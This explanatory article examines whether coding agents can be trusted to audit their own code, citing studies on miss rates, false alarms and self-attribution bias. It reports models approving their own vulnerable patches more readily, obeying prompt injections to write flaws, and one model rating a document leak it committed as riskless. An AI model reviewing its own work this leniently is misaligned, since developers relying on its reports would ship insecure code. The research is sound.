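# Can coding agents be trusted to audit their own code for vulnerabilities?

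## What is a self-audit, and what would make it trustworthy?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and change code. A developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, reads the error messages and edits again until the task looks finished. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. Developers often then ask the agent to check the new code for security flaws. This check is a self-audit when the model doing it also wrote the code.

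A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. SQL injection is a standard example. Many websites keep user records in a database and fetch them with queries written in SQL. Suppose a program builds its query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, as in this line from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026): `SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ${id}`. A visitor who types `7` gets record 7. A visitor who types `7 OR 1=1` gets every record in the table, because the database treats the extra text as part of the command. The usual repair is a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text separately so the database treats it only as a value.

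The vulnerable version of this program returns the right record to every ordinary visitor and passes any test a developer writes for ordinary use. Software teams use security reviewers to catch flaws that such tests miss. A tester checks whether a change does what its author intended, while a security reviewer checks what else it allows by looking at where outside input enters, what it can reach, and who has permission to send it. The reviewer then passes the change or flags it and describes the flaw.

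### Forms of AI review

AI reviews differ in how much the reviewer shares with the writer. They share the most when a model checks its own code within a single reply, either in its intermediate reasoning or in a remark at the end. Veracode has suggested that reasoning steps "function like an internal code review", and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning wrote secure code in 70% to 72% of its test tasks, compared with an average of 55% for all models. Those models also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that reasoning made the code more secure.

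A self-audit can also happen in a later turn of the same conversation, slightly more removed from the writing of the code. The developer asks whether the code is secure, or runs a command that asks for them. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes such a command, which gives the model a specialised prompt covering SQL injection, faulty authentication, insecure data handling and several other common problems. The developer can then ask for fixes in the same session. It helps that the model knows what the code is for, but its earlier plans and assurances are still in the conversation and may bias its judgement. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

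In a fresh-session review, the same model checks the code in a new conversation, without the exchange that produced it. This usually happens on a pull request, a proposed change that a team inspects before merging it into the shared code. Microsoft (2026) describes how a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action reads the changed lines along with the title, description and comments, then posts its findings. The review is therefore not fully separate from the writing. If a coding agent opened the pull request, it probably wrote the description too, so the reviewer starts from the agent's summary of what the change does.

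Some coding agents delegate the review to a sub-agent, a second instance of a model with its own conversation and a narrow assignment. The separate role arguably makes the sub-agent somewhat more independent of the agent that wrote the code, but this depends a good deal on who writes its instructions. The coding agent usually does, and if it leaves out a file or says the code has already been tested, the sub-agent starts with the same omission or assumption.

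In all of these arrangements, the same model can both write the code and audit it. Cross-model review uses a different model to check the code, but the two models may have learned from much of the same material. Veracode attributes insecure AI code partly to training on public repositories, where old and unsafe patterns are common. Models from different developers train on many of the same repositories.

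Commercial products often combine several of these forms. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) distinguishes a generator that produces code, a checker that analyses it and an attacker that tries to break it, and observes that some projects largely intertwine the generator and the checker. A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Ship, a set of review agents for pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that, with one command, Claude pushes a change, opens the pull request, reviews it, and addresses the feedback and any failing checks. A separate agent can approve routine changes under a policy written by the team, which can require human sign-off for other changes. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approval agent in observe-only mode.

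### How much code AI writes, and how often it is insecure

Self-audits matter more as AI writes a larger share of code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025. Anthropic is an extreme case, but Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the share at roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools.

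AI code review has spread along with AI code writing. In October 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Security, its vulnerability scanner, to check every change to a codebase after an initial full scan. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) describes a button beside each finding that opens a Claude Code session to repair it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) dates the release of Claude Ship to 23 November. By 2 December, Claude Security also worked inside GitHub Actions, which runs automatic jobs when someone opens or updates a pull request. It looks for vulnerabilities and recommends fixes within the pull request, as Smith reported in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (2026). A team that uses Claude Code and any of these products has Claude as both author and reviewer. Whether that is a self-audit in the strict sense depends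 on whether the same version of Claude does both jobs.

Veracode publishes the best-known ongoing measure of how secure AI-written code is. It sells security scanning, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its spring 2026 test had 80 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, a model had to complete a function that could be written safely or unsafely, and the prompt gave no security instructions. Veracode then checked the answers with its own static analysis tool, which applies fixed rules to code without running it, and calculated the share in which the tool found no flaw of the kind being tested.

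For about two years the average pass rate stayed near 55%. In October 2026 Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, which means that even they produced a known flaw in more than a quarter of the tasks.

The rise from July's 56% is less certain than it looks. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) found that the 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the pass rates average only 50.4% across the four kinds of flaw and 52.9% across the four languages. Veracode may have weighted the tasks unequally, but it did not explain the difference. In July it had tested 11 models rather than 18, so some of the gain may come from the addition of newer models. The press release also gives the previous record as 68%, although Veracode's spring update had reported scores of 70% or more for GPT-5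 reasoning models.

The results for each type of flaw are more useful for judging self-audits. In October the models avoided weak cryptography in 87.4% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83.7%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a stranger's text as code, in only 18%, and log injection, in which unfiltered user input can forge entries in a program's log file, in 12.6%. Veracode's explanation is that a model can recognise an unsafe database query from a single line, but has to follow input through several functions or files to recognise cross-site scripting or log injection. A reviewer also has to trace input this way to catch those two flaws.

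Ilya Kabanov, an independent researcher, found worse results when he tested four models using two other benchmarks and 200 tasks. The models solved the tasks correctly 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw, as Lagonsin reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (2026). Checkmarx, another security vendor, funded the study and said that it had no influence on the design or the conclusions. The tasks in both studies give the model a chance to go wrong, which much everyday programming does not, so we can't conclude that a third or more of all AI-written changes are vulnerable. The studies do establish that current models, when not prompted for security, write flawed code often enough to give a reviewer real work.

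### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers measure how well a reviewer does that work. The miss rate is the share of vulnerable code that the reviewer passes as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe code that it flags as vulnerable. Both are needed because a reviewer could get a miss rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by passing everything.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are vulnerable, and that the reviewer misses 20% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The reviewer catches 80 vulnerable changes and passes 20. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe changes and passes the other 810. In total, it passes 830 changes, of which 20, or 2.4%, are vulnerable, and flags 170, of which 80 are vulnerable.

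The review reduces the share of vulnerable code from 10% of all changes to 2.4% of those that pass. However, more than half of its warnings are wrong, even though its false-alarm rate is only 10%. Safe changes outnumber vulnerable ones by nine to one, so a small error rate on the safe changes produces more warnings than a high success rate on the vulnerable ones.

The reliability of a clean verdict also depends on the share of changes that are vulnerable. If *p* is that share, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of passed changes that are vulnerable is *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). The table applies this formula to the same reviewer and three writers. The last row uses the 38% failure rate from Veracode's October test.

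| Vulnerable changes per 1,000 | Changes passed | Passed changes that are vulnerable | Changes flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 893 | 2 (0.2%) | 107 | 8 (7%) |
| 100 | 830 | 20 (2.4%) | 170 | 80 (47%) |
| 380 | 634 | 76 (12%) | 366 | 304 (83%) |

Nearly every flag is a false alarm when the writer is careful. When the writer is careless, most flags are right, but about one in eight changes that pass review is vulnerable. A team that knows only its reviewer's error rates cannot tell which situation it is in.

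Vendors seldom publish either rate. KIberblick reports Anthropic's claim that thousands of organisations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with Claude Security since April 2026. That total doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the tool missed or how often it flagged safe code. Pogorelec reports another Anthropic claim, about its Claude Code team, where automated review is one part of a broader process. Between June and September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process catches ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about security, because teams mostly revert changes that break something, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed in working code for years.

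To measure the two rates properly, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. They can identify those flaws from a public record of past vulnerabilities, a static analysis tool or an attack that demonstrably works. If their list omits a real flaw, they will count a correct report of it as a false alarm and won't count a failure to report it as a miss.

### Four conditions for trust

A self-audit deserves trust to the extent that it meets four conditions, each of which researchers can test.

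The reviewer must miss few of the model's own flaws. A low miss rate on code from other sources is not enough, because a model's flaws are not a random sample of all flaws. On Veracode's tasks, they were mostly cross-site scripting and log injection. If the model is also poor at noticing these two, it has a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw it tends to both produce as writer and miss as reviewer. Its miss rate on its own code would be well above its miss rate on a general benchmark. In the example of 1,000 changes with 100 vulnerable ones, raising the miss rate from 20% to 60% would leave 60 vulnerable changes among the 870 that pass, or 6.9%. The developer would have little chance of noticing, since most changes pass review at either rate.

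A trustworthy self-audit must also raise few false alarms, or people will stop reading its warnings. Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) describes an experiment by the security vendor Echo in which three models examined three open-source projects and produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable problems, documented behaviour and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because they count findings rather than safe pieces of code, and some of the discarded findings were duplicates. False alarms do more harm when an agent acts on them itself, since it may then rewrite code that had nothing wrong with it.

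Verdicts should also be stable. The same code should get the same answer when the developer reruns the review, rewords the question or renames a variable. Instability is especially dangerous when an agent keeps revising and resubmitting code until the reviewer has no objections. If a reviewer misses a particular flaw in one run out of five, purely by chance, and the agent's revisions never touch that flaw, the chance of at least one clean verdict in three runs is 49%. Stopping at the first clean verdict therefore makes the agent more likely to accept a mistaken one than if it ran the review only once.

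Finally, the report must be honest. It should describe the checks the model actually carried out, include everything it found, and claim no more than the work supports. Livshits points out that serious vulnerabilities tend to lie behind long chains of unusual conditions, and that in a large codebase "not found" often means only that the search never got there. Even after a thorough search, an honest report would therefore say which files and kinds of flaw the review covered, and would not call the code secure without qualification. Honesty matters most if the model inserted a flaw on purpose, because error rates on accidental flaws are weak evidence of what such a model would choose to report.

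## How many of its own vulnerabilities does a model find?

Few researchers have directly measured how many of its own vulnerabilities a model finds. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them, and the models recognised 70 (79%). Developers should probably expect worse from a self-audit, because the programs were short and the flaws were mostly of one well-known kind. They also did not measure how often the same models flag safe code.

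### A test with proven flaws

For their main study, Blain and Noiseux wrote 500 prompts for security-sensitive programming tasks, 100 each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and the handling of outside input. Seven models answered every prompt, producing 3,500 programs. Their analyser, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the programs as vulnerable, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate varied more by type of task than by model. COBALT flagged 87% of the integer arithmetic programs but only 25% of the cryptography programs.

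COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns. For some patterns, it then writes the condition for failure as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds such values, they are an input that triggers the flaw. Z3 found one for 1,055 findings, and the others are based only on a pattern match.

A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for *n* whole numbers with the line `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. Each number takes four bytes. In 32-bit multiplication, results of 2³² or more wrap around and start again from zero. Z3 finds *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. Four times that is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program therefore reserves room for only one number and may then write about a billion more past the end of it, overwriting other data in memory. This is an integer overflow, and the usual fix is to check the size of *n* before multiplying.

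The proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C would do this multiplication in 64 bits, so the same *n* would cause no overflow. A "proven" flaw therefore exists under the analyser's assumptions, which may not match the machine that runs the program. Blain and Noiseux tested seven selected findings and confirmed six in practice. Four were memory errors, one was a password hash they could crack, and one was a SQL injection that extracted every record from a test database.

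The self-review test used an earlier, smaller collection of 250 programs that five models had written from 50 prompts. COBALT had flagged 162 of them, and Z3 had proved flaws in 90. The researchers gave each of these 90 programs back to the model that wrote it and asked for a security review, apparently without including the conversation that had produced the code. One request timed out, leaving 89 reviews. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its flawed programs, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19 and GPT-4o 12 of 18.

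### Why models write flaws they can recognise

Blain and Noiseux compare the 78.7% recognition rate with the 55.8% of programs that were vulnerable, and call the difference a generation-review asymmetry. Subtracting one number from the other would be meaningless, because they come from different prompts and partly different models, and one is a share of flaws while the other is a share of programs. But the asymmetry also appears within the smaller collection, where COBALT flagged 64.8% of the programs and the five models that wrote them later recognised most of the proven flaws. Telling the models to follow good security practice while writing reduced the share of flagged programs only to 60.8%, and made essentially no difference for memory allocation.

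The likely explanation is that a model writes code a small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Most C code on the internet reserves memory without an overflow check, so when a user asks for a working function, the most likely continuation has no check either. When a user asks for a security review, the most likely continuation is a list of flaws, and what the model has learned about overflows now affects the output.

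In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that stores passwords with a fast, unsalted hash, which makes them easy to crack, but can name the problem when asked to review the code. They collected more than 60,000 programs from 12 models and tested them for function and security. In 86% of cases where a program worked but was insecure, all of the same model's other attempts at the task were insecure too, so asking the model to try again will seldom remove such a flaw. The model's confidence while writing was also a poor guide to whether the code was secure.

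The same researchers looked for the missing knowledge in the models' probabilities. They showed a model a finished program and measured how likely it was to reproduce each piece, once under instructions to review for security and once under instructions to review for style. A line was suspect if it became much less likely under the security instructions. When eleven openly available models scored their own code this way, the most suspect line was the vulnerable one in 51% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random ordering. These figures cover only flaws that a static analyser could also place on a particular line, so they leave out many missing checks. The signal was weaker in some smaller models, and for three of them it was less useful than the model's confidence for choosing the secure program from several attempts.

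Models sometimes flag their own vulnerabilities in code comments. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven AI tools and counted 995 vulnerabilities in the resulting 567 programs. In some of the programs, the model had added a comment such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" but left the insecure line in place.

Morkonda and colleagues also write that models can identify vulnerabilities in their own code and in code from other models, but they tested only GPT-4o as a reviewer, not Claude or Gemini. GPT-4o looked for six of the twelve kinds of flaw in the study, and the static analyser CodeQL looked for the rest. Their results add up to 60 flaws reported by GPT-4o in its own 81 programs and between 53 and 69 in the programs from each of the other tools. GPT-4o therefore flagged its own code at about the same rate as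 other code. But the researchers had no independent list of the flaws it was looking for, so they could not calculate what share it missed. The results also don't show whether GPT-4o was lenient towards its own code, because that code may have contained more or fewer flaws than the other tools' code.

### How far to trust the 79%

The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 89 programs. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 86%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several models answered the same 50 prompts. The samples for individual models are too small to rank them. GPT-4o's 12 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 84%.

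There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the analyser, so they have an interest in showing that models and rival tools miss what it finds. The test also included only flaws that Z3 could prove. It left out cross-site scripting and log injection, which models produced most often in Veracode's October test, so the 79% doesn't measure whether a model notices them in its own code.

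The most serious gap is the lack of safe programs. A reviewer that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 100%, as Mistral Large did. *The state of AI for security* describes a benchmark that includes safe code, built by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which sells security services. About half of its nearly 10,000 scored code samples are vulnerable. The rest look dangerous but contain a fix, or run in an environment that blocks the attack. Twelve models judged each sample in a single answer, without tools. AWS tried both a direct question and a prompt that asks for proof of an exploit, meaning a way to attack the code.

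| Model and prompt in AWS's test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, direct question | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct question | 1.1% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct question | 0.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof of exploit | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct question | 5.2% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 16.8% | 24.9% |

Mistral Large flagged nearly every sample in AWS's test as vulnerable, so its perfect score in the self-review test is much less impressive. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, and AWS kept only samples that models had found difficult, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary code. Even so, the two models with the best recognition rates in *Broken by Default* both flagged more than four-fifths of AWS's safe samples.

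Claude Opus 5 did best under the direct question. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them vulnerable, it would catch 95 of the vulnerable changes and flag about 374 safe ones, so four out of five warnings would be wrong. Asking for an exploit would reduce the false alarms to about 224, but the model would miss 17 vulnerable changes instead of 5.

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge programs written by six models. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, it missed 79% of the insecure ones. With AWS's direct question, the same model missed about 1%. The two studies used different code, and some of Rahman and colleagues' security tests enforce a limit that the task never mentioned and a reviewer could hardly guess. But much of the difference in miss rates probably comes from how readily the model raises an alarm.

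### Static analysers on the same flaws

Models look better when compared with conventional tools. Blain and Noiseux ran six widely used static analysers, including CodeQL and Semgrep, on the smaller collection, and together these missed 88 of the 90 proven flaws, or 97.8%. The other two were caught partly by luck, because Semgrep flagged a risky text-handling function in those programs without detecting the overflow that Z3 had proved.

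This comparison favors COBALT, because the flaws were by definition ones it could prove, and they were mainly integer overflows. Most static analyzers match known patterns or trace outside input through a program, and neither method determines whether a multiplication can exceed 32 bits. The researchers also ran CodeQL on a 64-bit system, where some of these overflows could not happen, so it may have been right not to report them. The researchers' explanation also doesn't cover all 90 programs, since 22 were in Python, whose ordinary integers do not overflow.

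Broader tests also suggest that static analysers miss most vulnerabilities. In the *SPLASH* study, four static analysers together reported a relevant flaw in only 15% of the insecure programs, and in 12% of the secure ones. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects. CodeQL found 14% of them, while the coding agents Codex and Claude Code found 62% and 72% respectively.

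### Whole projects

Li and colleagues used vulnerabilities from existing open-source software, so their study did not test self-audits. Most evidence about AI review of large codebases has the same limitation. Livshits sees every reason to expect that models will find flaws in generated code as effectively as in human-written code. That is plausible when the reviewer has no connection to the writer, but a model reviewing its own code could have the same blind spots it had when writing it.

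Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each agent could search the project and run commands. The vulnerabilities they missed tended to be in larger files. In one case, both agents searched a file of more than 17,000 lines and missed a memory leak because they didn't recognize that one of the project's own functions reserved the memory. When Li and colleagues supplied the names of all such functions, Codex's success rate on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. An agent that audits code in the same conversation where it wrote the code may have an advantage here, because it has already had to learn which functions the project uses.

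Li and colleagues then ran the agents on current versions of 24 projects and modules, where nobody knew in advance what they would find. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were wrong, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were wrong. The share of warnings that were wrong was 20% for Codex and 79% for Claude Code. This share is called the false discovery rate, and it is a different measure from the false-alarm rate.

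Many of the wrong warnings came from agents looking at too little of the program. Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could return early without releasing the memory it had reserved, but the calling function released the memory in that case. Codex made more than 30 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 20. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex's extra checking helps explain its lower error rate.

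The comparison favours Codex in one respect, because Li and colleagues used it to decide which warnings were correct, including its own. People checked 621 of these decisions and agreed with 94%, so the overall results are probably right, but leniency towards its own warnings could explain some of the difference between the agents.

### Several flaws in one file

Benchmarks often give a model one flaw to find, but an agent that has built a whole feature may have left several. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar et al., 2025) used the model Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite real source files so that they contained one, three, five or nine kinds of vulnerability. Five models then had to list every kind present.

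Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files that contained one, and 46% in C files that contained nine. It listed all nine correctly in only about 5% of those files. The other models showed the same decline in C, C++ and JavaScript, as if they stopped looking after the first few discoveries. Python was an exception, and Llama's rate there rose from 51% to 59%. (The Python results for one other model, Mistral Small, are identical to its C results, which suggests a copying error.)

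Qwen2.5-32B was also one of the reviewers, so it was looking for flaws it had planted itself. In C it did worst of the five models, finding 70% of flaws when there was only one and 15% when there were nine. This is only loosely comparable to a self-audit, because the model had planted the flaws on request. The scoring also counts every requested flaw as planted, so some apparent misses may be flaws that were never there. All five models are old, and newer ones may be more thorough. But the result is a reason not to treat a long list of findings as a complete audit, since correct warnings don't show how many flaws were missed.

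### Repeated runs

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reports the same findings when it reviews the same code repeatedly. They had five configurations of Claude review ten small JavaScript applications five times each, using the same prompt. Their reference list was the 44 findings from a static analyser sold by Snyk, their employer, so a finding outside the list could still be correct.

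When a Claude configuration found a flaw on Snyk's list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 findings). The additional findings were much less consistent. Of 161, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. A developer who ran the audit twice could easily get two different sets of extra warnings and have to investigate both.

Repeating the reviews did not reliably show which findings were correct, though. In one application, all 25 reviews reported a SQL injection in a function that only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 reported a SQL injection that Snyk's analyser had missed and that was probably real. The models could also repeatedly miss the same vulnerabilities. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting gave very similar results in all five runs, and every run missed all the places where a visitor could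 reach files outside the permitted folder. Static analysis did better there because it checks every place where a pattern occurs, while the models tended to report only one or two examples.

### The newest models

These results may be out of date because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a vulnerability, which means noticing the weakness in the code, from exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses it. Announcements often conflate the two. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

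The evidence was much less clear on finding vulnerabilities, the skill a self-audit needs. The best models already had nearly perfect scores on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI also found that 21 notable organisations had recorded far more serious vulnerabilities after the release, with the May count 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use.

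The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and reported four false positives. This suggests that the older tools had already found most of what Mythos could find, although curl is only one project and is unusually well tested.

Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage of Mythos is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. A model that can build a working attack can avoid some false alarms by confirming that a flaw is real before reporting it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early use of Mythos and GPT-5.5 still depended on people to direct the models and validate their findings.

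Getting better at exploiting code helps a model confirm that code is vulnerable more than it helps confirm that code is safe. As AWS points out, a working exploit proves that code is vulnerable, but no comparable test proves that it is safe. A failed attack may mean that the code is sound or that the model tried the wrong attack.

Newer models also leave fewer flaws in their code. On 80 of the *SPLASH* tasks, 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for the openly available models on the full set of tasks. The remaining flaws may be harder for the same model to recognise, since it has learned to avoid many of the obvious ones. If so, its miss rate on its own code could stay high even as it gets better at reviewing code in general. None of these studies measured that rate for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos, and both Anthropic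 and OpenAI have released newer models since.

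## Does a model judge code more leniently because it wrote it?

Models tend to judge their own code more leniently when they review it in the conversation where they wrote it. Most of this leniency disappears when someone pastes the code into a new conversation, even with a note saying the model wrote it. The best evidence for both points comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of which date from August 2025.

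### The same code in different places

The study kept the code fixed and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline condition, the researchers put the code in a user's message at the start of a new conversation and asked for a rating, as in a fresh-session review. In the later-turn condition, the code appeared in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-reply condition, the model wrote the code and rated it in one message.

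One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch (a set of code changes) and rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely it was to be correct. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

The researchers measured the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Its ratings of failing patches rose considerably and its ratings of passing patches rose less, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

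The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 is larger than it looks, because small differences near the top of the scale can mean large differences in the share of failing patches a reviewer misses. Suppose the ratings of passing and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of passing patches. It would then miss about 2% of failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99, about 24% with 0.92, and about 33% with 0.89. Real ratings won't follow these curves exactly.

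Those results are about code that fails its tests, not code with a vulnerability. To study security, Khullar and colleagues used only patches in which the model had obeyed a prompt injection and written a vulnerability. A prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Since every patch was vulnerable, every approval was a miss. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. We can't tell from the ratio alone how high the miss rate became, since rises from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. The set also contained no safe patches, so we can't tell whether the false alarm rate changed.

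It is unclear whether the bias is worse when the model reviews its code in the same reply or in a later turn. GPT-5's AUROC was lowest in the same reply, but approvals of insecure patches rose most in the later turn. A developer therefore can't count on avoiding the bias by letting the agent finish before asking for a review.

Some of the largest shifts came from a task in which the model handled a company's email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

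### What triggers the leniency

Telling a model that it wrote the code has little effect. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in new conversations. They told the model that it had written the patches, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote them. Each model's average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten across these three conditions. Ratings shifted a lot only when the conversation itself implied that the model had written the code.

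Telling a model that its answer came from a different model may weaken an existing bias toward that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave them advice from a fictitious second model and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. This difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. The questions were short and factual, so the same label might have less effect on how a model judges a long piece of code.

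The leniency is also strongest for code the model has just generated. Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and each other's patches in the same conversation formats, and found that the bias was concentrated in models' ratings of their own patches. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a follow-up question is a gentler prompt than a fresh request, because a gentler prompt should raise the ratings of other models' code too.

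The pattern has exceptions. In some computer-use scenarios, models rated risky actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own, even though the researchers had supplied them. But when essays the models hadn't written appeared to be their own, seven of the ten models became more critical on average. Position in the conversation can therefore affect a model's judgment without real authorship, but the effect is less predictable.

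The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. When longer reasoning did weaken the bias, they suggest it may have done so by putting more text between the model's original output and its rating.

The researchers leave the mechanism to future work. One possibility is that a model trained to behave consistently sticks to its earlier commitment when it gives the rating. The leniency appeared in models that the researchers consider very unlikely to be scheming, so it is weak evidence of bad intent, even though it could look like a model covering for itself.

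### Why fixed tests overrate self-reviewers

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of code with known flaws, most of it written by people or other models. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias entirely, even if it uses the same conversation format as the finished product.

Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99, even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. When GPT-5 rated the same kind of patches in the same formats after writing them itself, its AUROC was 0.92 and 0.89. A developer who saw only Claude's result might conclude that the formats were harmless and choose the minimum rating for approval accordingly. Because the reviewers were different models, this comparison doesn't show how much Claude's AUROC would drop on its own code. The tests across many pairs of models make the general point more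 convincing.

Blain and Noiseux's 79% detection rate apparently came from reviews without the original conversation, and AWS used a fixed set of samples, so neither test would measure the extra leniency of an agent that is asked "is this secure?" just after finishing a feature. Developers who audit code this way should probably expect a higher miss rate than those studies found.

A better test would have the agent write new code and review it in the same conversation, and would then compare its verdict with an independent check. This takes more work, because someone has to identify the flaws in each new batch of code. Reviewing in the same conversation is also simple to build, and it can be cheaper because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

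The study has a similar limitation, because its tasks were simple and had little of the back-and-forth of a real coding session. An agent may work through hundreds of steps and summarise the earlier ones when the conversation gets too long. Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether the bias grows or shrinks over such a session, or whether it persists after the agent summarises its earlier steps.

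### Errors a model leaves in its own answer

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct mistakes without being asked. It inserted the same error into either a user's message or the model's own answer, then let the model continue. If the model corrected the user's error, it evidently knew enough to correct its own. The study covered 14 openly available models without extended reasoning and mostly used arithmetic and mathematics.

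The average self-correction blind spot was 64.5%. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's success rate when an error is in its own answer rather than in the user's message, not the share of its own errors that it fails to correct. If a model reached the right answer in 80% of cases with the user's error and in 28% with its own, its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

The inserted errors also weren't mistakes the models had made themselves. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that share of the errors they had missed. The rest may have been beyond the models' ability, in which case removing the bias wouldn't help.

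The blind spot seems to come largely from training. In common training sets for models without extended reasoning, the typical answer contains no self-correction words such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples with such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

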